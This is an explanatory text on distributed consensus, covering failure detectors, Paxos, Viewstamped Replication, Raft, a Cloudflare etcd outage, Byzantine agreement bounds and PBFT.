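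A detector is judged by its completeness and its accuracy. Strong *completeness* means that every working process eventually suspects each crashed process permanently, while weak completeness requires only that at least one working process does. A detector that always suspects everybody is complete but useless, so *accuracy* limits false suspicions. Strong accuracy means that nobody suspects a process before it crashes. Weak accuracy means only that at least one working process is never suspected. Both forms of accuracy also have an "eventual" version, which needs to hold only from some unknown time on.

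Two forms of completeness and four of accuracy give eight classes of detector. Processes can turn weak completeness into strong completeness by sending one another their lists of suspects, so the classes effectively differ only in accuracy. Consensus is possible as long as one process survives if weak accuracy holds from the start, but a majority must survive if accuracy holds only eventually.

The weakest of the eight classes combines weak completeness with eventual weak accuracy. Suppose process E has crashed and A, B, C and D are working. A detector in this class may wrongly suspect B, C and D for the whole run, and A for the first hour. It is good enough if some working process keeps suspecting E and, after some point, no working process suspects A.

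Chandra and Toueg's protocol shows how such poor information can be enough. The processes again take turns as coordinator. In each round, every process sends the coordinator its current estimate of the decision and the round in which it adopted that estimate. The coordinator waits for estimates from a majority, picks the most recently adopted one and sends it to everyone. Each process either receives and adopts this estimate, or suspects the coordinator and refuses. If a majority reply and all of them have adopted the estimate, the coordinator announces it as the decision.

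A false suspicion can stop a round from reaching a decision, but it can't make processes decide on different values. Once a majority have adopted a value, every later coordinator hears from at least one of them and keeps that value, because it must choose the most recent estimate. Once the false suspicions of a working process A have stopped, the protocol finishes when A next becomes coordinator, because all the working processes wait for its message. If the detector never becomes accurate, the processes may wait forever without deciding.

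Designers usually build failure detectors with time-outs. Each process regularly announces that it is alive, and the others suspect it of having crashed if they hear nothing for a while. If a suspected process turns out to be alive, they stop suspecting it and wait longer for it in future. Under partial synchrony, the time-out eventually exceeds the real delay and false suspicions stop. In a fully asynchronous system they may never stop, and no design can fix this, because a detector that did would solve consensus and contradict FLP. Failure detectors therefore still need a timing assumption or something equivalent, but they separate it from the rest of the protocol, which a designer can then prove correct without mentioning seconds or network delays.

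Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg (1996), in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, proved that if a failure detector can be used to solve consensus, the processes can use its output to imitate a detector with weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy. It must therefore supply at least as much information about crashes as that detector does. When a majority of processes survive, this much information is also sufficient, so it is the minimum required for consensus.

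*The CHT Play*, by Gärtner, Guerraoui and Kouznetsov, explains the proof in terms of leaders, showing how the processes can extract from any sufficient detector a service that eventually names the same working process to all of them. The processes pool the detector's outputs, and each uses them to simulate many runs of the consensus algorithm, starting with the inputs 00000, 10000, 11000 and so on up to 11111. The outcome must be 0 for the first set of inputs and 1 for the last. In the simplest case, it changes cleanly from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring sets, which differ only in the input of one process, *p*.

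That process must be working. If it had crashed, the pooled outputs would eventually allow long simulated runs in which *p* does nothing. In such runs, the other simulated processes could not tell the two sets of inputs apart and would decide the same value for both. So the processes can safely choose *p* as leader, and since they share their data, they all end up with the same choice. (The proof is harder when one of the neighbouring sets of inputs can lead to either decision.) The processes thus find a live process using the same walk along the inputs that FLP uses to prove that agreement may fail. The simulations would be far too slow in practice, but the proof only has to show that a method exists.

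### Accepting values that are close

A designer can also weaken the problem instead of changing the system. In *approximate agreement*, each process starts with a number, and every working process must finish with a number within the range of the inputs and within a chosen tolerance of the others' results. Deterministic processes can do this even in FLP's asynchronous system. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson already knew this when they began looking for an exact algorithm.

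A simple method for crash faults works in rounds. With five processes and one permitted crash, each process sends its number to all, waits for four numbers, and moves to the midpoint between the smallest and the largest. Suppose A, B, C, D and E start with 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. If A and B miss the 16, they receive numbers from 0 to 12 and move to 6. If C, D and E miss the 0, they receive numbers from 4 to 16 and move to 10. The gap has shrunk from 16 to 4. In the next round each process misses at most one number, so it receives at least one 6 and one 10 and moves to 8.

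Convergence can be slower. Suppose A starts with 0, the others start with 16, and A's messages always arrive too late for the current round. The others stay at 16, while A moves to 8, 12, 14 and then 15. The gap halves each round, which is the slowest it can shrink. Any two processes receive at least three numbers in common, so the ranges of the numbers they receive overlap. Two overlapping ranges within the current spread have midpoints at most half that spread apart. If the designer knows that all inputs lie between 0 and 1,000, every process can stop after ten rounds, when the results are within 1 of each other.

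FLP does not apply to approximate agreement because the results can change gradually. In exact agreement on 0 or 1, the outcome has to jump from 0 to 1 at some point as the inputs change one by one from 00000 to 11111, and the adversary exploits that jump. Approximate results can move from 0 to 1 in small steps, so two runs that look identical to one process may have slightly different results at other processes.

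Rounding can't turn this into exact agreement. If two databases finish with 0.49 and 0.51, they are very close, but one rounds to "abort" and the other to "commit". Approximate agreement suits quantities such as sensor readings or clock corrections, where a small difference does no harm, and is no help in deciding which of two payments came first. (Another weaker problem, *k*-set agreement, permits up to *k* different decisions.)

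### Routes in deployed systems

Services that replicate data on a known set of machines mostly rely on timing to make progress. The lock service Chubby and the data store etcd require a majority of machines to record each decision, and use time-outs to replace a leader that stops responding. If a time-out is too short, they lose time choosing a new leader, but their records stay consistent. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), the award citation for Dwork and colleagues, says that partial synchrony gave practitioners "the right tool" for building fault-tolerant systems.

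Some older systems made their failure detectors correct by crashing any process they wrongly suspected. Chandra and Toueg describe the Isis toolkit, which makes such a process crash itself so that applications never see a false suspicion. The system loses a working process, at least until it rejoins under a new identity. Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Guerraoui (2002), in *A Realistic Look at Failure Detectors*, wrote that most of the reliable distributed systems they knew used a membership service that tried to imitate a perfect detector in a similar way.

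Designers can also combine failure detectors with randomization. *Failure Detection and Randomization* (Aguilera and Toueg, 1998) presents a protocol that is certain to terminate if its failure detector is accurate and terminates with probability 1 if the detector is not. The protocol needs only two rounds when nothing fails and the detector makes no mistakes.

Randomness is most useful where an attacker may delay messages on purpose, because a protocol that waits for the network to stabilize cannot progress until the attacker stops. Recent work on fully asynchronous protocols therefore concentrates on Byzantine faults. Abraham and Stern describe one family of protocols that first fixes a large set of processes that have completed a certain step, and only then draws a leader at random. If the leader belongs to that set, the decision is settled. Otherwise, the processes try again.

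## Paxos and the separation of safety from progress

Chubby's replicas use Paxos to agree. Paxos is a consensus protocol for networks that may lose, duplicate or delay messages and for machines that may crash and restart. *The Part-Time Parliament* (Lamport, 1998) presented it as the voting procedure of an ancient Greek legislature, and *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) explained it again without that story. Paxos never lets two machines decide differently, however bad the timing is, but it reaches a decision only when the timing is good enough.

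### One decision among five machines

Suppose five machines must choose whether a bank account processes a deposit or a withdrawal next. In the simplest vote, each machine accepts the first request it receives, and a request with three votes wins. Lamport points out that this vote can get stuck. If two machines accept the deposit, two accept the withdrawal and the fifth crashes, the other four have no majority and can't find out how the fifth voted. The machines must therefore be able to vote again without contradicting a decision that the first vote may already have produced.

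Paxos handles this by numbering the votes. Each attempt is a *ballot*, and no two machines ever use the same ballot number. For instance, A may use only 1, 6, 11 and so on, B only 2, 7, 12, and E only 5, 10, 15. A ballot has two phases, each consisting of a request and a reply:

1. *Prepare.* A machine that wants to propose something picks a ballot number higher than any it has used before and sends it to the others.
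2. *Promise.* A machine that receives this number replies unless it has already answered a higher one. It promises to accept nothing more in any lower-numbered ballot. It also reports the highest-numbered ballot in which it has accepted a request, if there is one, and what the request was.
3. *Accept.* Once the proposer has promises from three machines, possibly including itself, it asks them to accept a request. If any of them reported an earlier acceptance, the proposer must use the request from the highest-numbered ballot reported. Otherwise it may propose what it likes.
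4. *Accepted.* Each machine accepts the request unless it has promised a higher number in the meantime. When three machines have accepted in the same ballot, the decision is final.

Every machine writes its promises and acceptances to disk before it replies, so that it still keeps to them after a restart.

In the following run, A proposes the deposit and E the withdrawal. E's prepare message reaches C before A's accept request does.

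| Ballot | Proposer | Promises from | Request proposed | Machines that accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, B, C | deposit | A, B |
| 5 | E | C, D, E | withdrawal | C, D, E |
| 7 | B | A, B, C | withdrawal | A, B, C |

When E asks for promises, C, D and E have accepted nothing, so E can propose the withdrawal. A's request then reaches C, perhaps hours late, and C refuses it because it has promised ballot 5, which leaves the deposit with two votes. In ballot 7, B hears of two acceptances of the deposit and only one of the withdrawal. B proposes the withdrawal again because it was accepted in the higher-numbered ballot. Choosing the deposit because it had more acceptances would overturn a final decision.

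If A's request had reached C first, the deposit would have won with three votes, and C would have reported it to E, which would then have had to propose the deposit too. So the outcome depends on which of two messages reaches a single machine first, as in the FLP proof. Suppose instead that C crashes before it replies to E, and nobody can tell which message came first. E still needs a third promise and must get it from A or B, both of which report the deposit, so E proposes the deposit. This is the only correct choice if C had accepted the deposit, and it does no harm otherwise. Unlike the databases in two-phase commit, the other machines don't need to find out what C did.

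### Why there cannot be two decisions

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Suppose three machines accept a request *v* in ballot *m*, which makes *v* the decision, and suppose a proposer in some later ballot proposes a different request. Let *k* be the lowest-numbered such ballot.

The proposer of ballot *k* had promises from three machines. Any two groups of three among five overlap, so at least one of these machines, X, also accepted *v* in ballot *m*. X must have done so before it promised ballot *k*, because afterwards it would have refused. Its reply to the proposer therefore mentioned ballot *m* or a later one, so the highest-numbered ballot that the proposer heard about was in the range from *m* to *k* − 1. The request in all of those ballots was *v*, because *k* is the first exception. The proposer therefore had to propose *v* as well, which is a contradiction.

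This argument depends on time only through the order of two events on one machine. It holds even if messages are delayed, duplicated or lost, and if any number of machines crash and restart with their disks intact. It also holds if two machines act as leader at the same time, since a machine that receives messages from both compares their ballot numbers.

### Duelling proposers

The proof says nothing about whether a decision ever comes, and Lamport shows how two proposers can prevent one indefinitely:

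1. A gets promises for ballot 1.
2. Before A's accept requests arrive, E gets promises from the same machines for ballot 5, and they refuse A's requests.
3. A tries again and gets promises for ballot 6 before E's accept requests arrive, and the machines refuse those.
4. E moves to ballot 10, A to ballot 11, and so on.

No machine crashes in this run and the network delivers every message, yet no machine ever accepts anything. Either request could still win at any point, so the system stays bivalent, in the terms of the FLP proof. A designer might try to end this duel by changing how the machines number their ballots or when they retry, but the FLP result implies that a deterministic protocol without timing assumptions would still have some other endless run.

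The practical remedy is to let only one machine, the leader, make proposals. If the leader can reach a majority and no other machine interferes, its ballot will succeed once it picks a high enough number. Choosing a leader is itself a problem of agreement, and Lamport notes that, because of FLP, a reliable method of electing one must use either randomness or real time, such as time-outs. But the data is safe even if the election is unreliable. If the machines wrongly treat the leader as failed and elect another, the two leaders may block each other's ballots for a while, and the ballot rules still prevent conflicting decisions.

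A leader also reduces the number of messages Paxos needs when replicas must agree on a long list of requests. A new leader can send a single prepare message that covers all future positions in the list, since it doesn't have to specify what it will propose until the second phase. After that, each request takes one round trip between the leader and the other replicas. If an earlier leader crashed and left positions 136 and 137 empty while 138 was settled, the new leader fills the gap with requests that do nothing.

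### Two independent discoveries

Lamport found Paxos while looking for an impossibility proof. In a note on *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), he describes Echo, a file system that colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation's research center built in the late 1980s. Its builders claimed it would stay consistent despite any number of non-Byzantine faults and would make progress whenever a majority of the processors were working. Lamport decided this was impossible and tried to prove it. "Instead, I discovered the Paxos algorithm", he writes. A footnote in the 1998 paper tells the same story about the fictional mathematicians of Paxos, who were trying to prove that no satisfactory protocol existed when they found conditions under which ballots can't conflict. They then designed the protocol to maintain those conditions.

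The Echo builders' claim is compatible with FLP if "working" includes working fast enough. The progress condition in Lamport's paper explicitly requires that a majority of the legislators be in the chamber and that nobody enter or leave it for a sufficiently long time. The legislators carry hourglasses because they could not meet this condition without measuring time. In his note, Lamport credits the claim about Echo, not FLP, with starting the work.

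Lamport submitted the paper in 1990, but it took eight years to appear. The referees found it mildly interesting but wanted the Greek story removed. Lamport also sent it to several researchers, including Nancy Lynch, and later asked them whether a database could stay consistent through any number of failures and resume once more than half its processes were working again. None of them connected the question with Paxos. Edward Lee and Chandu Thekkath were, as far as one of them knows, the first engineers to use the protocol. They needed a commit protocol for a storage system called Petal, and had given up on implementing an older one, three-phase commit, because they found the textbook description hard to understand.

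Meanwhile, Brian Oki and Barbara Liskov at MIT had developed nearly the same protocol. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, writes that they began work in the autumn of 1985 and did not know of Paxos. They wanted to keep data available for programs written in Argus, a language for distributed computing. Oki and Liskov (1988), in *Viewstamped Replication*, observe that an earlier method, in which one primary machine updates backups, worked only if a crashed machine could be distinguished from a broken network. This is generally impossible, so they designed their method not to depend on it.

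In Liskov's later description, the primary puts requests in order and executes one only when *f* + 1 of the 2*f* + 1 machines have a record of it. If the backups receive nothing from the primary before a time-out expires, they move to a new "view" with a different primary. Each view has a number, which serves the same purpose as a ballot number in Paxos. The new primary first collects records from *f* + 1 machines, so every request that the old primary executed appears in at least one machine's records.

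Liskov and Cowling's *Viewstamped Replication Revisited* describes Viewstamped Replication as a replication protocol that contains a consensus protocol very similar to Paxos. Burrows treats the two as the same. Brooker (2014), in a post called *Viewstamped Replication*, reports a later comparison that found them not exactly equivalent. In one form of replication, every replica executes the requests, while in the other, only the leader executes them and sends the resulting changes to the rest. This difference hardly matters for what FLP leaves possible, because both protocols rely on overlapping majorities for safety and use time-outs only to make progress.

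### What engineers said about the theorem

Burrows, who designed Chubby, acknowledges FLP most clearly. He writes that Paxos is safe without timing assumptions, but that "clocks must be introduced to ensure liveness", and that this "overcomes the impossibility result of Fischer et al." Chubby thus relies on timing assumptions only for liveness. Burrows also warns practitioners about protocols that assume more about their environment than asynchronous communication. When a Chubby leader failed, the replicas usually elected a new one within a few seconds, but sometimes took as long as 30.

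In *Paxos Made Live* (2007), Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone describe how they rebuilt Chubby's database on Paxos. They don't cite FLP, although Chandra had helped to develop the theory of failure detectors a decade earlier. Still, they built their tests around the distinction between safety and liveness. Each test began in "safety mode", injecting random crashes, network outages and delays. The system had to remain consistent but could report that it was unavailable. The test then stopped injecting faults, gave the system time to recover and switched to "liveness mode", in which every operation had to complete. Running these tests on several hundred machines exposed protocol errors that took weeks of simulated time to appear.

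Their record of production failures shows the limits of the protocol's guarantee. The first release ran too many worker threads, which starved more important ones, so the system kept timing out and replacing its leader. Each change sent a crowd of clients to the new leader and overloaded it too. This disrupted progress, as one would expect when timing goes wrong. When the engineers went back to the old version in one data center, an inexperienced operator loaded an old snapshot by mistake, which lost 15 hours of data. The proofs about Paxos don't cover operator mistakes or damaged disks. A machine with a damaged disk may lose the record of its promises and then break them, so Google stopped such a machine from voting until it had observed one complete decision that began after it started to rebuild its records.

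Ongaro and Ousterhout's *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2014) presents Raft, a protocol they designed because they found Paxos too hard to understand and too far from what builders need. It took them almost a year to understand Paxos completely. Raft is organized around an elected leader. It divides time into numbered terms, and in each term a machine votes for at most one candidate for leader, which needs a majority to win. A machine refuses its vote if the candidate's record of requests is less up to date than its own, so a new leader always has every request that earlier leaders finalized.

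Ongaro and Ousterhout required that Raft's safety should not depend on timing, and wrote that its availability "must inevitably depend on timing". They give the condition as a chain of inequalities:

*broadcast time* ≪ *election time-out* ≪ *average time between failures of one machine*

Sending a message to all the machines and collecting the replies takes 0.5 to 20 milliseconds in their account, and a typical server runs for months between failures. A time-out of a few hundred milliseconds fits easily between the two. If exchanging messages took longer than machines usually stay up, no candidate would stay up long enough to win an election.

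Raft can run into a similar duel when several machines time out together and each votes for itself, so that none wins and they all try again at the same moment. Raft makes this less likely by having each machine pick its time-out at random. Ongaro and Ousterhout measured the effect by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-machine cluster under conditions that encouraged split votes. When all the time-outs were exactly 150 milliseconds, an election consistently took more than ten seconds. When the machines chose time-outs between 150 and 155 milliseconds, the cluster was without a leader for a median of 287 milliseconds. With a range of 50 milliseconds, the worst of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds. Very short time-outs made recovery faster still, but below about 12 milliseconds the leader had trouble getting its messages out before other machines started a new election.

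### Cloudflare's outage of 2 November 2020

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, lost much of its control plane for six hours and 33 minutes. Customers use the control plane to change their settings. At times a quarter of API requests failed, and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal. The network that serves websites kept working. Lianza and Snook, in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, trace the outage to a network switch that began dropping some of its traffic at 14:43 UTC.

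The switch carried messages between two of the three machines in an etcd cluster, which runs Raft. Node 1 could no longer reliably reach node 3, the leader, but both could still reach node 2. Because node 1 received no messages from the leader, it kept calling elections and voting for itself, while node 2 kept voting for node 3. In Raft, a leader steps down when it receives a higher term number, so each new election interrupted the cluster's work. The cluster could not accept writes until the switch recovered, six minutes after the fault began.

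Nodes 2 and 3 were a majority, both were running, and they could communicate. Ongaro and Ousterhout had written that consensus protocols for practical systems are normally available under those conditions, so the basic protocol did not fit that description. Their paper contains a rule that should help, under which a machine that has recently heard from a leader ignores requests to vote for another. They had introduced the rule to deal with machines that had been removed from a cluster. Google's engineers had met a related problem, in which a leader with a poor connection kept returning with a higher ballot number and displacing its successor.

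Most of the outage had a different cause. Two database clusters used etcd to announce that their primary databases were healthy. While etcd rejected writes, these announcements stopped. The management software, one level above the consensus protocol, wrongly treated the primaries as failed and promoted a replica in each cluster. The promotions lost no data, but because of a defect in the software, all the other replicas had to be rebuilt. One of the databases handled logins and could not carry its load without a replica, and the rebuilding took until 21:20.

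Lianza and Snook first called the switch fault Byzantine because the machines had conflicting views of the cluster. In a postscript, they accept other specialists' correction that it was an *omission fault*, in which messages go missing but none are false.

### Stalling before diverging

Paxos, Viewstamped Replication and Raft are designed so that when the timing assumption fails, the system stalls but its data stay consistent. Giving up progress first makes sense for payments and locks because a stalled system can resume when the network recovers, whereas contradictory decisions are permanent. Cloudflare's etcd cluster stalled for six minutes, as this design intends, but that did not protect the services that depended on the cluster. The company later changed how readily its software promotes a replica.

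Some systems let safety depend on timing in order to run faster. In plain Paxos, even reading a value requires a round of messages, because the other replicas may have elected a new leader. Chubby's leader instead holds a *lease*, a few seconds in which the other replicas promise not to elect anyone else, and answers reads from its own copy. If its clock ran much too slowly, it might go on answering after the lease had expired and return an out-of-date value. The leader therefore treats the lease as shorter than the other replicas do, but its reads are still guaranteed to be correct only if the clocks run at nearly the same speed.

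### Protocols in use

Raft is now the usual choice in open-source infrastructure. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) lists production systems that run it, including the service directory Consul, the messaging system Kafka, the databases TiDB, CockroachDB and YugabyteDB, and etcd, which stores the state of Kubernetes clusters. ScyllaDB, another database, uses Raft only to coordinate changes to its schema and to the set of machines. Aeron Cluster, which serves financial trading systems, also runs Raft. TigerBeetle uses Viewstamped Replication. Google built Chubby and the database Spanner on versions of Paxos.

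The main drawback of these protocols is delay. A leader can't confirm a request until a majority of the machines have acknowledged it, and each exchange of messages is slow when the machines or their clients are far apart. *CD-Raft* (2026) tries to reduce this delay by choosing a better location for the leader and returning results to clients sooner. Such changes affect the speed of decisions, and their designers still have to show that the safety argument holds.

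That argument also covers only the protocol, and a working system contains much more. Chandra and his co-authors found that a page of pseudo-code grew into several thousand lines of C++, with extensions that nobody had proved correct. According to *Federated Formal Verification*, none of the Raft and Viewstamped Replication systems it lists has a published machine-checked proof of its own code.

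## Byzantine faults and the one-third bound

Paxos and Raft assume that a faulty machine may stop or lose messages but never sends false ones. Designers of aircraft computers could not assume this. In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins, so their safety would depend on computers that constantly adjusted the controls. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a computer for such an aircraft, designed at the research institute SRI. The designers aimed for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour during a ten-hour flight, but expected a single processor to fail about once in 10,000 hours. SIFT therefore ran each critical task on several processors, typically three, and used the majority result.

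No test could confirm such a low failure rate, so Wensley and colleagues had to prove it mathematically. They allowed for the worst possible behavior of a failed part unless they could prove that it was sufficiently improbable.

This decision caused trouble with the clocks. SIFT's processors could work with clocks up to 50 microseconds apart, but the clocks drifted and needed regular correction. In the traditional method, each of three clocks reads the other two and sets itself to the median. This works if a faulty clock shows the same wrong time to the other two. But suppose A is 20 microseconds ahead of B, and the faulty clock C appears to A to be 10 microseconds ahead of A, but appears to B to be 10 microseconds behind B. A and B are then each the median of the three times they read, so neither is corrected, and they drift apart until the system fails. This can happen without malice if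 C sends out a badly degraded pulse, because slight differences between two detectors can make them register it at different times.

Wensley and colleagues reported that no algorithm for three clocks can survive a Byzantine fault, but that they had an algorithm for four. Until then, people had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, according to Lamport's note on the 1980 paper that contains the proof.

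### Generals and traitors

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) assumes a synchronous system in which the receiver of a message always knows who sent it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story. Lamport says in a note on the second paper that the main reason for it was to give the problem its new name. The generals were originally Albanian, but this changed after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

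In the story, a commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to several lieutenants by messenger. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The bound is:

*Without signatures, agreement despite f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 processes.*

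Suppose there are three generals, and the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 knows that one of the other two is a traitor but can't tell which.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, and then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each of the others still has two true versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay their orders honestly, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same conclusion. (They retreat if there is no majority.)

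With more than one traitor, the lieutenants also have to relay second-hand reports, and the number of messages grows quickly. Lamport and colleagues give it as up to (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − *f* − 1), which is six for four generals and one traitor but 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors.

Even if the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal. Approximate agreement, which avoids the FLP impossibility result, is therefore still subject to this bound.

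### The ring of six

Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like the one about Lieutenant 1, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt give the clearest rigorous proof in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* (1985, reprinted 1990).

Suppose a protocol lets three processes, A, B and C, agree on 0 or 1 despite one Byzantine fault. If the non-faulty processes all start with the same value, they must decide on it. Now take two copies of each process and connect them in a ring:

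A₀ – B₀ – C₀ – A₁ – B₁ – C₁ – back to A₀

The copies marked 0 start with the value 0, and those marked 1 start with 1. Each copy runs its usual program. Since every A has one B and one C as neighbours, and likewise for the others, no copy can tell that it isn't in an ordinary system of three. None of the six is faulty. The protocol was never meant for a ring, but three pairs of neighbours receive exactly what they could receive in a system of three with one faulty process:

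- *A₀ and B₀* both start with 0. A faulty C could send A what C₁ sends A₀, and send B what C₀ sends B₀. A and B would then have to decide 0, so A₀ and B₀ decide 0.
- *B₁ and C₁* both start with 1. A faulty A could send B what A₁ sends B₁, and send C what A₀ sends C₁. B₁ and C₁ therefore decide 1.
- *C₁ and A₀* start with different values. A faulty B could send C what B₁ sends C₁, and send A what B₀ sends A₀. C and A would have to agree, so C₁ and A₀ decide the same value.

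But A₀ decides 0 and C₁ decides 1, so no such protocol exists.

The result extends to larger systems. Suppose six processes could tolerate two faults. Three processes could then each simulate two of the six, and one faulty process would corrupt only the two it simulates. This would give a protocol for three processes and one fault, which is impossible. The same reasoning shows that 3*f* processes cannot tolerate *f* faults, for any *f*. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt also show that the network must remain connected after the loss of any 2*f* processes, and they apply their method to clock synchronization.

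### What signatures change

In the first of the three cases, the faulty C has to behave towards A as C₁ would. C₁'s messages depend on those from B₁, which depend on those from A₁, so C must simulate copies of A and B that start with 1. It can do this if messages are unsigned, but if every message carries a signature that nobody else can forge, C may need B's signature on a message that the real B never sent, and the proof fails.

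Lamport and colleagues give a protocol that uses signatures. The commander signs the order, and each lieutenant adds a signature and passes the order on. Suppose there are three generals, and the commander is a traitor who signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. When the lieutenants exchange orders, both see two conflicting orders with the commander's signature, and both apply the same rule, such as retreating. If a lieutenant is the traitor, it can withhold the commander's order but can't forge a different one.

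With *f* traitors, the lieutenants keep relaying each new order until it has *f* + 1 signatures. At least one signature is from a loyal general, who has already sent the order to everyone else. A traitor therefore cannot reveal an order to one loyal lieutenant too late for the others to learn of it.

This works for any number of generals. In his note on the 1980 paper, Lamport nevertheless says that 2*f* + 1 processors are enough with signatures. A computer such as SIFT needs that many if it also votes on its results, because the *f* + 1 correct processors must outvote the *f* faulty ones.

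The protocol depends on synchrony, because a lieutenant must know when no more orders can arrive. Lamport and colleagues therefore assume a maximum message delay and clocks that stay close together. Under partial synchrony, the one-third bound holds even with signatures.

### Why agreement takes f + 1 rounds

Both 1982 protocols need *f* + 1 rounds of messages. When Lamport showed Lynch an early version of the manuscript, she thought this was too slow and that a faster algorithm must exist. She and Fischer spent several days alternately designing faster algorithms and trying to prove that none could exist. They found a counterexample to each algorithm and eventually extended one counterexample into a proof of impossibility.

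The simplest case is four processes with one possible fault and only one round. Each process sends its input to the others and then has a list of four values, one from each process, on which it must base its decision. If nothing is faulty, all four processes have the same list and must agree, so each list corresponds to one decision. The list 0000 must give 0, and 1111 must give 1. Now consider the lists

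0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111.

Neighbouring lists differ in the value from a single process. If that process is faulty, it can send 0 to one process and 1 to another, so two non-faulty processes can hold the two lists in the same run. These two processes must agree, so neighbouring lists give the same decision. Therefore 0000 and 1111 give the same decision, which is a contradiction.

After two rounds, each process has a table of what every process reported about every other. Lynch describes a similar chain of tables from all zeros to all ones, each differing from the one before in a single entry. With two faulty processes, two non-faulty ones can hold neighbouring tables in the same run, so two rounds are too few for two faults. In general, *f* rounds are too few for *f* faults.

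The lower bound on rounds also holds when messages are signed, and even when the only faults are crashes. Signatures reduce the number of processes a synchronous system needs, but not the number of rounds it needs in the worst case.

### PBFT

Nearly two decades later, most replication methods that could survive Byzantine faults were still either too slow to use or dependent on synchrony. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, wanted replication that could withstand attacks on the Internet, where relying on synchrony is dangerous. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, removed replicas that seemed faulty. An attacker who controlled one replica could slow down non-faulty ones until the system removed them, and compromised replicas might then make up a third or more of those that remained.

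Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, never removes a replica. Its safety doesn't depend on timing, but the FLP theorem implies that its liveness must, so Castro and Liskov assume that message delays eventually stop growing faster than the protocol's time-outs.

PBFT uses 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* faulty ones, and Castro and Liskov explain why fewer would not be enough. The *f* faulty replicas may never answer, so the service must be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f* of its *n* replicas. But the replicas that have not answered may only be slow, and *f* of those that answered may be faulty. The *n* − 2*f* answers from non-faulty replicas must outnumber the *f* faulty ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

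To tolerate *f* = 1 faulty replica, PBFT uses four replicas, and a quorum consists of 2*f* + 1 = 3 of them. Any two quorums share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 replicas, and at most one of these is faulty, so at least one is correct. In Paxos, two quorums may have only one machine in common, which is enough if machines never send false messages. One shared replica would not be enough in PBFT, because it might be the faulty one and could send conflicting messages to the two quorums.

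One replica is the leader. A client's request goes through three phases:

1. *Pre-prepare.* The leader gives the request a number, which determines its place in the order, and sends this to the other replicas.
2. *Prepare.* Each replica that accepts the number tells all the others. Once a replica knows that three replicas, including the leader and itself, have given this request the same number, it is "prepared".
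3. *Commit.* Each prepared replica announces this to the others. Once a replica has three such announcements, counting its own, it executes the request when it has executed all earlier ones.

The client accepts a result when two replicas have sent it the same answer, because at least one of them must be honest.

The prepare phase protects against a leader that gives the same number to two requests. Each request would need a quorum of three, and any two quorums share at least one honest replica, which would never support both requests. This is not enough if the leader changes. Suppose only replica X is prepared, executes the request, and then becomes unreachable. The next leader might find no evidence of the request among the other three and give its number to a different one. The commit phase prevents this by making replicas wait to execute a request until three have announced that they are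 prepared. At least two of those three are honest. A new leader must hear from three of the four replicas, counting itself, so at least one of these two is among them.

A change of leader begins when a replica has waited too long for a request to be executed. It stops working with the current leader and sends the others a message to move to the next replica in a fixed order. In Paxos, a new leader accepts what the other machines report, but a PBFT replica must prove that it was prepared by showing signed messages from the others. The new leader forwards these proofs when it announces which requests it will carry over, so that every replica can check the choice. A single faulty replica can't force a change unless it is the leader. If the new leader also fails to make progress, the replicas move to the next one and double the time-out.

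Castro and Liskov tested PBFT with a file server, using a benchmark that copies, reads and compiles a collection of files. With four replicas, it took 64.5 seconds, 26 per cent longer than the 51.1 seconds taken by an unreplicated version of the same server. It took only 3 per cent longer than the standard unreplicated server that came with the operating system, but that comparison favours PBFT, because the standard server had to write some changes to disk before it replied, while PBFT could rely on its other replicas to keep the data. For a request that did no work, replication increased the response time from 0.82 to 3.35 milliseconds.

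These tests used one client on an isolated network and did not include a change of leader, which the library did not yet implement. They show that replication against Byzantine faults had acceptable overhead in normal operation, but not how the system would perform under attack.

### Fewer messages or fewer rounds

Later designers kept PBFT's structure and tried to reduce the number of messages. In its prepare and commit phases, almost every replica sends a message to every other, so with 100 replicas each phase takes about 10,000 messages. In HotStuff, a later protocol, the replicas send their votes to the leader, which combines them into a single certificate and sends it back to everyone. This takes about 200 messages, but each exchange of votes requires two trips across the network instead of one. *PBFT*, a chapter of an online book, describes HotStuff as PBFT reorganized for linear communication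 and Tendermint, a protocol used in blockchains, as PBFT with some changes. HotStuff still requires 3*f* + 1 replicas.

Other protocols save time by leaving out a round of votes. In PBFT, two rounds, prepare and commit, follow the leader's proposal. A fast protocol lets a replica decide after one round, as soon as *n* − *f* replicas have voted for the proposal. Without the commit round, however, a new leader may be unable to determine what the replicas decided under the old leader.

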